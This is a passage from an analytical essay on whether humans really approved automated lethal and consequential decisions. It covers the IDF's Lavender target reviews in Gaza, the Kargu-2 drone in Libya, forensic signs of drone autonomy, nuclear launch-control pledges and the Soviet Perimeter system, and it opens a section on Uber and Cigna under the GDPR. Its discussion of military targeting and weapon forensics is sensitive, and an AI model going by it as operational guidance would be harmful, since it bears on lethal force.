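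The two sides may disagree less about the civilian limits than they seem to. A. said that officers could bomb a junior suspect along with 20 civilians "even without special permission". The military official suggested that an interviewee in the film had confused permission to kill a set number of civilians with a threshold above which a higher command must sign off. A. could have been describing strikes that fell below such a threshold. If so, relatively junior commanders could approve strikes they expected to kill up to 20 bystanders, but an observer still would not know whether anyone weighed those deaths case by case.

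### What an approval time can show

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which five officers could complete in a working week. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 6,170 hours, or a week's work for about 154 people. A large army could find that many staff.

B.'s account also suggests that the checks were short because of the procedure, not a lack of time. Fifty checks in a day would take about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, and a little over four hours at five minutes each. He may have had plenty of other work, but he explained the speed by saying that early checks had shown the program "getting it right" most of the time, after which officers checked only the target's sex.

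A short approval still doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the target. A bank manager may sign a loan in 20 seconds because a colleague spent two days on the file. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sign-offs are this quick in 90% of organisations with no real review and in 40% of those where someone reviewed the case earlier. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, so an observer who began at even odds would then be about 69% sure that there had been no real review. B.'s statement about what he checked is stronger evidence than the 20 seconds, because it rules out one stage at which the review could have happened.

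The pace of the bombing doesn't settle whether the approvals were real decisions either. According to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, the army said that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day. Ten teams of lawyers and commanders working in shifts around the clock would have had about 34 minutes for each target, which is enough for a real decision if the file was sound. Ben Daniel also cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. If the account is accurate, the people producing approvals were under pressure from the prime minister.

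The IDF could resolve most of this from its own files. It would need to show the time spent on the same target at every stage, and whether anyone opened the raw intelligence. Observers would learn even more from the number of rejections. With an error rate of 10%, reviewers who were catching mistakes would reject about 100 of every 1,000 names as the wrong person, so three rejections per 1,000 would mean that the review was failing. The files would also show whether all seven stages were carried out for junior suspects in October 2023, which a general description of the process does not establish. An observer would want similar records to interpret the 1.2-second reviews at the insurer Cigna.

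### How much the insiders' word is worth

The officers had good access to part of the process. B. knows first-hand what he did, so an observer should prefer his account of it to a spokesman's. He is a much weaker source on what lawyers and commanders did later, and the IDF's criticism on that point is fair. Its other criticisms are less consistent. On 11 September 2026 the IDF said nobody could verify whether the film's interviewees had served in the army at all. Thirteen days later the official was confident that all of them had worked in analysis, but conceded that the military had not seen the full film.

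Six witnesses are stronger evidence than one, but all six reached the public through one reporter. The Guardian's coverage used the same accounts, so it adds no witnesses. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts, and Dawn reported that the White House said it had not verified them either. Not all of the film's 24 interviewees are new witnesses, since +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) says that some of their testimony had already appeared in the magazine's earlier investigations. At least one had a different kind of access, since The National (2026) reports that he helped to develop Lavender and felt "uncomfortable". The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". This source may be independent or may be one of the same people.

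The claims also come from different numbers of witnesses. Four sources gave the figure of 37,000, but only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. An observer can reasonably write that an officer reported spending 20 seconds per name, but not that the Israeli army spent 20 seconds per name.

The sources, the reporter and the IDF all have motives that bear on their credibility. Abraham told GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources are whistleblowers and others talk openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. The second group has little reason to invent misconduct, so a detail that both groups report is more credible. B. was admitting to something shameful, which usually counts in a witness's favour, but saying that the machine chose and he stamped puts much of the blame on the machine. Abraham selected the quotations, and he is not neutral, since he co-directed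 a film that presents the killing of civilians in Gaza as intentional. The IDF has its commanders' legal exposure to consider.

Abraham's sources agree on the check of a target's sex and on the routine bombing of homes, but differ on numbers and dates. One put the civilian limit for a junior suspect at 20 and another at 15, which may reflect different weeks, since B. said that the limit fell to five and rose again. They disagree more seriously about how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted. E. said it lasted only a week or two, but another source said that the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking programs a few weeks into the war. Honest witnesses often differ like this, and the differences make a rehearsed story less likely, but they also leave the number of 20-second approvals very uncertain.

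Later outside research supports part of the officers' account. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which makes the officers' reports of errors more plausible. In Kurz's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), two researchers discuss an analysis which concluded that Lavender violates the law of war. A legal analysis can establish what follows if the testimony is true, but it adds no new testimony about the approvals. Outsiders still cannot fully test the reports without full access to the army's systems, as *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judged.

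### Whose approval it was

Both sides say that humans approved the strikes, and some of Abraham's sources say they took part in the approvals. But B. is identified only by a letter, and he described a routine without tying his 20-second checks to particular houses or dates. The anonymity that protects him from punishment also prevents an investigator from connecting him to a strike or checking whether he was entitled to approve it.

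It is unclear which of the people involved counts as the authoriser. B. cleared names. Someone else decided whom to track, and one source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks dropped. By the IDF's account, an operational commander then decided on the strike. If the commander relied on B.'s check while B. assumed the commander would look harder, the commander could have approved a strike on a man neither of them had examined. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also questions whether a second line of vetting really follows the machine's initial assessment.

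Approvals could also be out of date by the time of the strike. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was absent. Sources also said the army no longer made its usual post-strike checks when the target was a junior suspect, so it often did not know whether it had killed the approved target. The IDF says it assesses the aftermath of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

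## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya and what wreckage can reveal

Hardly anyone disputes that people approved the strikes in Minab and Gaza, but there are arguments about who approved them and how carefully. In Libya in 2020, it is unclear whether a person took part in some attacks. The dispute began with a short passage about a small Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in a United Nations report, and outside observers have never been able to settle it.

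The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area for a target, then dives and explodes. In spring 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish weapons and advisers, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar, who had been attacking the capital for a year.

### What the UN panel wrote

In paragraph 63 of the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the panel wrote that after the government's offensive began on 27 March 2020, remotely piloted armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, together with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" between operator and weapon, and called this a true "fire, forget and find"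 capability.

The panel claimed less than many headlines suggested. A weapon that doesn't need a link to its operator may still have one, and the word "or" means piloted drones may have carried out the attacks. The panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 attack, and the "March 2020" in many press accounts seems to be when the offensive began. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but grammatically these are losses among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

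The published evidence is thin. The panel's whole account of how the fighting changed has a single footnote, which lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The footnote doesn't link any of these to the sentence about programming. For the Kargu-2 itself, the panel referred readers to a one-page infographic. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2, but this shows only that the drone was there.

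That was nearly enough for the panel, whose job included reporting breaches of the arms embargo. Supplying a Kargu-2 was a breach whether a person or a program later chose the target, so the panel had little reason to reconstruct a particular attack. When it investigated explosive attacks on civilians, it had to follow its own rules and use at least three kinds of source, such as eyewitnesses, imagery of the damage and other organisations' investigations. It also kept some evidence in secure UN archives to protect its informants, so it may have had stronger evidence than it published.

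Later accounts were often firmer than the original. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a strike on one retreating column. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) reports, citing the panel, that the drone contributed to casualties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) summarises the panel as arguing that forces had used the Kargu-2 without human supervision. All three rely on the same few lines, so an observer should count them as one source.

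### The Turkish denials

İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's Presidency of Defence Industries, rejected the allegation of an autonomous attack. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said the Turkish Armed Forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order and a human also controlled navigation to the target. But he conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field".

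His answer described the procedures of the Turkish military, but the panel was writing about forces affiliated with the Libyan government. According to Live Science, it is not clear who deployed the drones. If a Libyan crew launched them, Turkish rules about the final order do not show what that crew did.

STM said that an operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions, in line with the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button", EurAsian Times reports. Before the panel's report, however, STM had advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes", according to ICRC. A manufacturer has a motive to exaggerate a drone's autonomy in a brochure and to play it down after a UN report, and neither of STM's accounts is evidence of how the Kargu-2 was used on a particular day in Libya.

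The two statements may be compatible, because STM apparently calls a drone "fully autonomous" even when a person orders the attack. In July 2025, STM released footage of six Kargus flying in formation autonomously before they attacked "designated targets" (STM, 2025). In another announcement, STM called a version that homes in on radio signals "fully autonomous", but said that in a field test it had dived on its target "under operator control".

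### Why the question stayed open

To settle the matter, an investigator would have needed the time and place of a specific attack, and then access to the drone's memory, its controller or its crew. The panel could not travel to Libya until late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended. In its last year of work, the panel sent Turkey eleven letters, and Turkey answered three. Demir's office answered neither of the two letters the panel sent it over the whole period, though the panel does not list their subjects. Haftar's forces had the most to gain from proving an unlawful attack, but they answered none of the seven letters the panel sent them.

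Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the same fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". His comments appear in a 2021 article from The Verge that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

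Better access might not have been enough. Zachary Kallenborn, whom UNIDIR credits as one of the first two people to report on the passage, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Recovering an airframe would therefore not change the odds that the drone had been used autonomously (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Even if autonomous use were proved, someone would still have had to launch the drone and choose the mode. Kallenborn told George Mason University that the only real question was whether an operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. Such an operator would have approved an attack on a class of targets, whatever the software recognised in that area, which is the same problem as Colonel X's "any rocket launcher in the northern sector".

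### Looking for autonomy after the event

In his 2025 essay, Kallenborn responds to this difficulty by proposing a general method, which is to examine how weapons behave in combat and what remains of them afterwards. Arms inspectors usually look for equipment, such as the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but autonomy is mostly software, and on some drones it may be only a setting. Inspecting the software in advance would not help much either. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) explains that armed forces would consider this far too intrusive and could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. Kallenborn's essay is based on *Sherlock Drone*, an article he wrote with Marcel Plichta for the RUSI Journal.

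The war in Ukraine has left many wrecks to examine. Kallenborn notes that Ukraine and Russia have fielded more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers. A wreck also has an advantage over a drone in a hangar, because the software on board, if anyone can read it, is the version that flew.

Reaction speed is one of his signs of autonomy. Suppose a truck comes out of a tunnel and a circling drone starts its dive a tenth of a second later. No remote operator could have watched the video and sent a command in that time, so nobody approved the attack after the truck reappeared. But an operator may have marked the truck before it entered the tunnel, and the software may have recognised it again. A slow reaction is weak evidence of human control, because a programmer can make a drone circle for ten minutes before it strikes.

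Observers can also detect autonomy by comparing the scale of an attack with the number of operators it would have needed. Suppose 200 drones attack 200 vehicles within two minutes, and the attacker has ten operators who each need 40 seconds to examine and approve a target. The operators could have approved at most 30 targets in that time, so nobody individually approved at least 170 of them during the attack. Altmann suggests a similar test for swarms, based on whether the number of independent groups would have required an implausible number of operators.

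The weakness of this test, as Kallenborn says, is that drones can follow preprogrammed routes. If the 200 targets were parked fuel trucks, planners could have picked them all the day before. He therefore looks for drones that react to unexpected events. A drone that turns when its target turns is not flying to fixed coordinates. But drones may also swerve to keep formation or avoid a collision, as STM's six Kargus presumably could, so the observer has to show that the drones changed their choice of target and not just their path.

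### Receivers, chips and flight logs

The radio receiver is the most informative part of a wreck. Kallenborn infers that a drone unable to receive commands probably operated autonomously. This is right about the flight, since nobody could have approved or cancelled anything after launch, but the drone didn't necessarily choose its own target. A person might have entered the coordinates of a particular building, as planners do for a cruise missile. A drone without a radio receiver may also have been under a pilot's control throughout the flight, through a long fibre-optic cable. If there is a receiver, human control was possible, but the crew may not have used it.

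Chips designed for AI are useful evidence mainly when they are missing. Kallenborn treats their absence as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, which seems sound for drones that recognise people or vehicles on camera. But the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and which its maker calls autonomous, searches for radar signals and dives on their source without anyone choosing the individual target. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons sent to the Tripoli government's side. An investigator who looked only for AI chips could wrongly conclude that such a weapon was not autonomous.

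An AI chip in a drone's wreckage is weak evidence that the drone chose its own target, because many drones use one only for terminal guidance, which steers the last stretch of the flight. The operator chooses a tank by marking it on the screen, and the software keeps the camera on it and steers the dive, even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. A drone that finds its own tank could contain the same camera, chip and receiver, and would also dive without a link. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to establish whether a person or the program marked the target before the dive began.

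Flight logs might contain that information. *Drone forensics* (Mistry and Sanghvi, 2021), a guide for police, explains that a drone's storage can reveal its route, take-off and landing points, and the pictures it took. On a military drone, a log entry for an incoming attack command just before the dive would be good evidence of a human decision. A switch to automatic targeting, followed by a dive with no further command, would be evidence against a human decision. A log showing only that the drone stopped receiving signals in the last seconds fits both autonomous attack and ordinary terminal guidance under jamming.

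Encryption or a self-destruct function will often leave no readable log, and Kallenborn adds that investigators lack the reference data for military drones that they have for commercial models. Loitering munitions also blow themselves up when they work, so the best-preserved specimens will tend to be duds and drones that were shot down. These can show what a model can do, but the drone that killed someone may have had different software or settings. The enemy will often reach the wreck first and has a motive to find evidence of autonomy in it, so an outside observer would want an independent laboratory to examine the memory before anyone altered it.

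### From a drone to a name

Kallenborn also recommends examining signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, which may include orders or discussions about using lethal autonomy. An order to launch in autonomous mode against anything on a certain road would be evidence against human control of the individual attacks, while a request to confirm one target, followed by a "yes", would be evidence for it. Of his indicators, only intercepts are likely to contain an officer's name. But the state that made the recording may be a party to the war and may refuse to reveal how it obtained the recording, and the crew may not have carried out the order.

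Doctrine, training and public policy are weaker evidence. A report that an army launched drones and left them to find targets is more plausible if the army trains crews to do this, and less plausible if its rules require an operator to confirm each target, though crews sometimes break rules. Kallenborn accepts that such material helps only as far as states are open about it. Demir's account of the final order is also evidence of this kind.

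Wreckage can sometimes rule out one explanation of how a strike was authorised. If the wreck has no means of receiving commands, the drone can't have received approval during the flight. If it has no sensor or program capable of selecting a target, a person must have chosen what to hit. Neither finding identifies the person who chose the target or shows that they were entitled to do so, since an operator can fly a drone by hand into a target that no commander has approved.

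The take-off point is probably the best lead from a wreck to a person. If a log places the launch in a field that one brigade held that morning, the investigator can narrow the search from an army to a few crews. To narrow it further, she needs evidence that stayed on the ground. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-affiliated centre on air power, advises analysts to examine the remote controller and the mobile device as well as the drone. The crew still has those, along with the duty roster, the orders and any control-station records, and the crew's own side decides whether outsiders see them.

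## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches

Investigators examined the strikes in Minab, Gaza and Libya after they happened. A government worried about another state's nuclear weapons needs answers in advance, because nobody may be left to investigate afterwards. It usually knows who would give the order, such as the US president. It wants to know whether missiles could be launched without that person's decision, and whether that person would make the decision or only approve a computer's conclusion.

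China, France, Russia, the UK and the US have all promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. These states probably mean what they say about the decision to launch. But none of the promises gives other states anything they could check, and several don't cover the information a leader would use to decide.

### What each pledge covers

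Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested in mid-2021 a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and that Defense Department officials found the idea weird. In 2022 the United States included such a pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out its nuclear policy, and made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and France. The Arms Control Association has collected these and later statements, and the table shows the key words from six of them.

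| Pledge | Key words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The information behind a decision, and carrying it out |
| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons, and "ultimate responsibility" for them |
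| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions only |
| US report, May 2026 | "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and carrying out, but no longer "all actions" |
| Russian report, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | The whole field, but no particular action |

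The information a leader receives matters because a leader can fully control the decision and still have no independent basis for making it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a chain of command with no people between the satellite and radar data and the confident recommendation given to the national leader. The leader is a human "in the loop", but all of their information comes from the machine.

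Something like this nearly happened in November 1979, when a training tape was loaded into a working US warning computer and produced a false alarm. A realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would report in a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system that combined the sensor data would almost certainly have treated it as a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the data to recognise the false alarm, and the US-China sentence of 2024 would not require that anyone be in a position to do so.

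The American wording has also become looser. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. By May 2026 the pledge covered "informing and executing" those decisions, without the words "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the change may only have been meant to shorten the text, but one analyst somewhere in the warning system would arguably satisfy the newer version.

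A president could decide to use nuclear weapons without anyone approving the individual strikes, which is the same problem as Colonel X's approval of a class of targets. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit their own targets. The United States has no nuclear weapons of this kind. Congress has gone further than the diplomats by requiring "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions, which Vaddi reads as also applying to commanders further down the chain.

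Russia's statement is the hardest to interpret. Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition, but "decisive role" has none either. The Russian report calls its approach an "immutable constant". However, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces called replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical", which describes the state of the technology and could therefore change.

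In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul, China declined to sign a declaration with the broader wording, which called for human control of "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons use, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports. Two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the narrower sentence. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that China's official summary of their meeting echoed the White House's. Vaddi considers it a win that both summaries included the sentence, but says "I wouldn't call it an agreement".

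### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks

The latest understanding between the two countries lacks even that. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, after returning from the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed at their September summit to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence".

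If Bessent is right, the agreement goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But in one interview he said that it covered "any" military decisions, and then only "major" military actions, and he did not say who decides what is major. In his phrasing, the machine also makes the decision and the human is only "involved", a standard that a person could meet by glancing at a screen.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that China's own account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version, but it is a general aim. The same phrase appears in the headline of Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, which covers what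 Xi told Trump in September. Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Bessent went to Shenzhen and may well have heard the exchange. He also called it one of the major achievements of the US president's trip, so he had a reason to make it sound firm. A third country that wanted to hold Beijing to the agreement could cite only one American official's summary, with no Chinese text.

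### How a launch crew knows that an order is genuine

The United States has a reliable way to establish internally who gave a nuclear launch order. The president proves his identity to a military command centre with a code from a card he carries. The centre then sends an encrypted order with its own codes, which launch crews compare with codes kept sealed in a safe. Below the president, two people must agree at each step that the order is genuine, and two must act together to launch. Lin writes that the human chain of command is meant to ensure that a properly authorised order reaches the launchers and that nothing launches without one.

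These checks establish that the order came from the person entitled to give it, but not whether it was a good order. The president doesn't need anybody's agreement, and a crew that confirms the codes learns nothing about what he knew, how long he had to decide or who advised him.

Another state cannot check whether the president authorised a launch. An American crew can trust the order because it holds matching secret codes, but if China held them too, it could forge an order as well as check one. A digital signature would avoid this problem, since anyone can check one without being able to produce one, but no president would send China a signed order to verify before launching the missiles.

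Such proof might be urgently needed if a single missile took off by mistake. The state that fired it would have perhaps half an hour to convince the target that nobody had ordered the launch. Failing to produce a signed order would not prove this, because a state that had ordered the launch would also withhold the order. A complete, hash-based record of the kind described in the glass-box proposal would be better evidence, though hardly anyone could examine it in time.

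The foreign state mainly worries that a launch order could bypass the codes. To rule this out, its inspectors would have to see the whole system, including the backups, and the owner would refuse. An inspector who learned that three relay stations carried every order would know which three to destroy first. If she learned that a president needed at least eight minutes to give an order, her country's generals could look for a way to strike in seven. (Both numbers are invented.) Knowing how crews recognise a valid message would help someone trying to block or imitate one. These are sound reasons for secrecy, but a state hiding an automatic launch system could give the same ones.

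Inspection might fail anyway. Lin argues that satellites could count silos and submarines but can't see software, and that an inspector can't tell what a computer does without viewing the code actually running on it. A determined state could disguise that code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

### What outsiders learned about Perimeter

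In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, so the Soviet Union built a second path to launch. This system, called Perimeter and often known as the Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation.

The Soviet leadership could switch Perimeter on in a crisis. The system would then use sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and would check whether it still had contact with the military command in Moscow. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, command rockets could take off and fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Perimeter entered service in January 1985.

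The public learned of the system from Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and a researcher at the Brookings Institution. He described it in a New York Times article, "Russia's Doomsday Machine", in October 1993, and discussed Soviet command arrangements at length that year in his book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*. The article's title suggested a machine that could end the world by itself, and many readers understood it that way.

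Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, replied in the same newspaper in February 1994 that it had a safeguard. He gave a fuller account in a 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control Cooperation*. Officers in a deep bunker had to act before the command rockets could fly, and they could do so only if the leadership had given permission in advance, contact was lost and the sensors had detected explosions. Yarynich thought that Perimeter made a hasty war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real.

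David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which drew on Yarynich and on the papers of a Soviet official, added that the designers had considered a fully automatic version but that the Soviet leadership had not adopted it. In the system the designers built, a small duty crew underground would have made the final decision.

Other insiders remembered the system differently. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that it could launch without any human taking part. Yarynich's account is more detailed and fits Hoffman's other evidence, so it is probably closer to the truth, but outsiders have never been able to inspect the system to check. McGuire still describes Russia as the only country with an automated decision system. He thinks Moscow wanted the system because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order.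 That motive fits a fully automatic system better than one that depended on a few officers in a bunker.

Outsiders waited almost nine years for a public description of Perimeter, and about 24 for Hoffman's. A serving commander of Russia's missile forces publicly acknowledged Perimeter in 2011. The initial information came from people who were willing to talk after the Soviet Union collapsed, and no treaty inspection contributed to it. Satellites would have helped little because the command rockets were converted from an ordinary missile.

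A crew that had lost contact with Moscow would have known little beyond what its instruments showed, much like the leader in Lin's imaginary chain. But if Hoffman is right, a person made the final decision. Russia could keep such a system in operation today without contradicting its 2026 report, because the crew's role would be "decisive".

### What the proposals would let another state check

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants nuclear states to install "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a human approves it. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he gives the example of keeping AI early-warning programs physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also bar AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans.

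Physical disconnection is the easiest idea in this debate to verify because, unlike an intention, it is something an inspector can see. But an inspection of one room on one day can't rule out a cable in another room, or one that engineers install after she leaves. Disconnection also doesn't improve the quality of the information the president receives, since an officer can still read the program's warning aloud.

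Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) first proposes a formal commitment to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. It then proposes technical talks between the nuclear states, regular reports by military officials and independent audits. Talks would produce statements by engineers, which are harder to keep vague than statements by presidents. Audits could produce real evidence, depending on who does them. A state might accept auditors from its own parliament, but a rival would have to take their conclusions on trust. Using auditors the rival did trust would raise all the same objections as inspection.

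Shared definitions would make clear what a pledge allows, though they would not show whether states are complying. Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that states have not specified which actions must stay under human control. States also disagree about what the system includes. For the United States, "nuclear command, control and communications" includes the infrastructure for planning, warning and decision-making, while in China it refers mainly to software and applications. If both promised to keep AI out of it, they would be promising different things. With a shared definition, if a defector or a leaked document described an AI program that ranked incoming threats, other states could tell whether the pledge allowed it.

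In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest that states replace promises about human control with a commitment to keep the risk of an accidental launch below a fixed level, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US regulator set a target of less than one large radioactive release per 1,000,000 years of a reactor's operation and left designers some freedom in how to reach it.

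To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram of the steps by which an error could lead to a launch. Suppose an AI warning system falsely reports an attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss one in 1,000 of these errors, operators miss one in 100 of the rest, and leaders act on one in 100 of the warnings that reach them. The yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000,000, which is a tenth of the limit. If automation bias makes the operators miss one in five instead, the risk rises to 1 in 5,000,000, which is twice the limit.

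The result can depend on how sceptical a few tired officers are, which another state has no way to measure. It couldn't rely on counting accidents either. If the risk had been constant, about 80 years without an accidental launch would show with 95% confidence only that it was below roughly 1 in 27 a year. The power regulator can demand a plant's records and send in inspectors, but a rival would receive only a number and perhaps a diagram. Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failings badly, and that states may find they can't calculate the risk with any confidence. They think even a failed attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. The proposal is a good tool for a state's own engineers.

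A state can also publish more about how it controls its nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to adopt and publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control. India has long said publicly that only a political council can authorise the use of its nuclear weapons, with a separate executive council to advise it. Such a disclosure is easy to make and reveals few weaknesses, but it comes from the party with the most to hide. If 95% of states that kept humans in control would publish such a policy, and 90% of those that did not would publish it too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Publication would then raise a foreign observer's estimate that the state keeps humans in control from 50% to about 51%.

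A more detailed disclosure would be better evidence. A single engineer could expose a false claim that "no AI program sends data to our launch centres", but "humans remain in control" is almost impossible to contradict. Exposure is more likely in countries where officials can talk to legislators and reporters. Yarynich, for example, spoke out about Perimeter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

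### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth having

Some people who doubt that anyone can check these pledges still welcome them. Lin calls them "useful and helpful", and thinks that states can reduce many of the risks by restraining themselves, whatever their rivals do. A pledge can help them do so, because an official who opposes a risky automation project can point to it. In the United States, Congress has made a version of the pledge national policy.

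States also have little reason to break a pledge to keep humans in control of launches. McGuire argues that removing the president from the decision would add a great deal of risk for very little benefit, since American crews train to obey a valid order and the system has backups in case a strike kills the leadership. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two leaders' statement did not arise from any fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to AI, and called it a good place to start.

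Saltini and Pan reply that such promises provide "little more than an illusion of safety". A government that believes it has dealt with the problem may stop looking at how a human in the loop can be misled. According to Su and colleagues, some officials from states without nuclear weapons also object that insisting on human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on human control from a declaration on military AI that it was seeking support for in 2023. Sceptics in Washington add that Beijing has a poor record on earlier commitments, such as a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) accepts this criticism but still recommends talks, partly because they could help each side tell an accident from an attack.

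The illusion is more dangerous with some promises than with others. A pledge about the launch decision is believable because a state gives up almost nothing by keeping it, but for the same reason the pledge changes little. States are much more tempted to automate early warning and targeting, where a few minutes could decide whether a leader can respond at all. McGuire himself says that AI has to be used throughout the American system, especially in warning and detection, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. The 2024 sentence covers the launch decision, which neither country wanted to automate. CNAS proposes that experts from both sides now work out what the pledge would mean in practice, and they would learn more by starting with the warning systems.

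## Uber and Cigna decisions that companies said a person had made

A court can order a company to explain how it reached a decision, whereas a nuclear state will not open its command system to a rival. Drivers who lost their Uber accounts and patients whose insurer, Cigna, refused to pay for tests have sued over decisions that the companies said their staff had made. Employees approved these decisions in some sense, but the drivers and patients argue that software had already made them.

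The outsiders who investigated Uber and Cigna got further than those who looked into Minab, Gaza or Libya. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court ruled that Uber's human reviews were little more than a formality. The same year, journalists published the number of denials that individual Cigna doctors had signed. The Cigna figures are the better evidence, although no court has yet ruled on them.

### The European rule on solely automated decisions

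Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Metikoš (2023), who annotated the Uber rulings for Dutch lawyers, describes the article as a prohibition. It has exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for a human to step in and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

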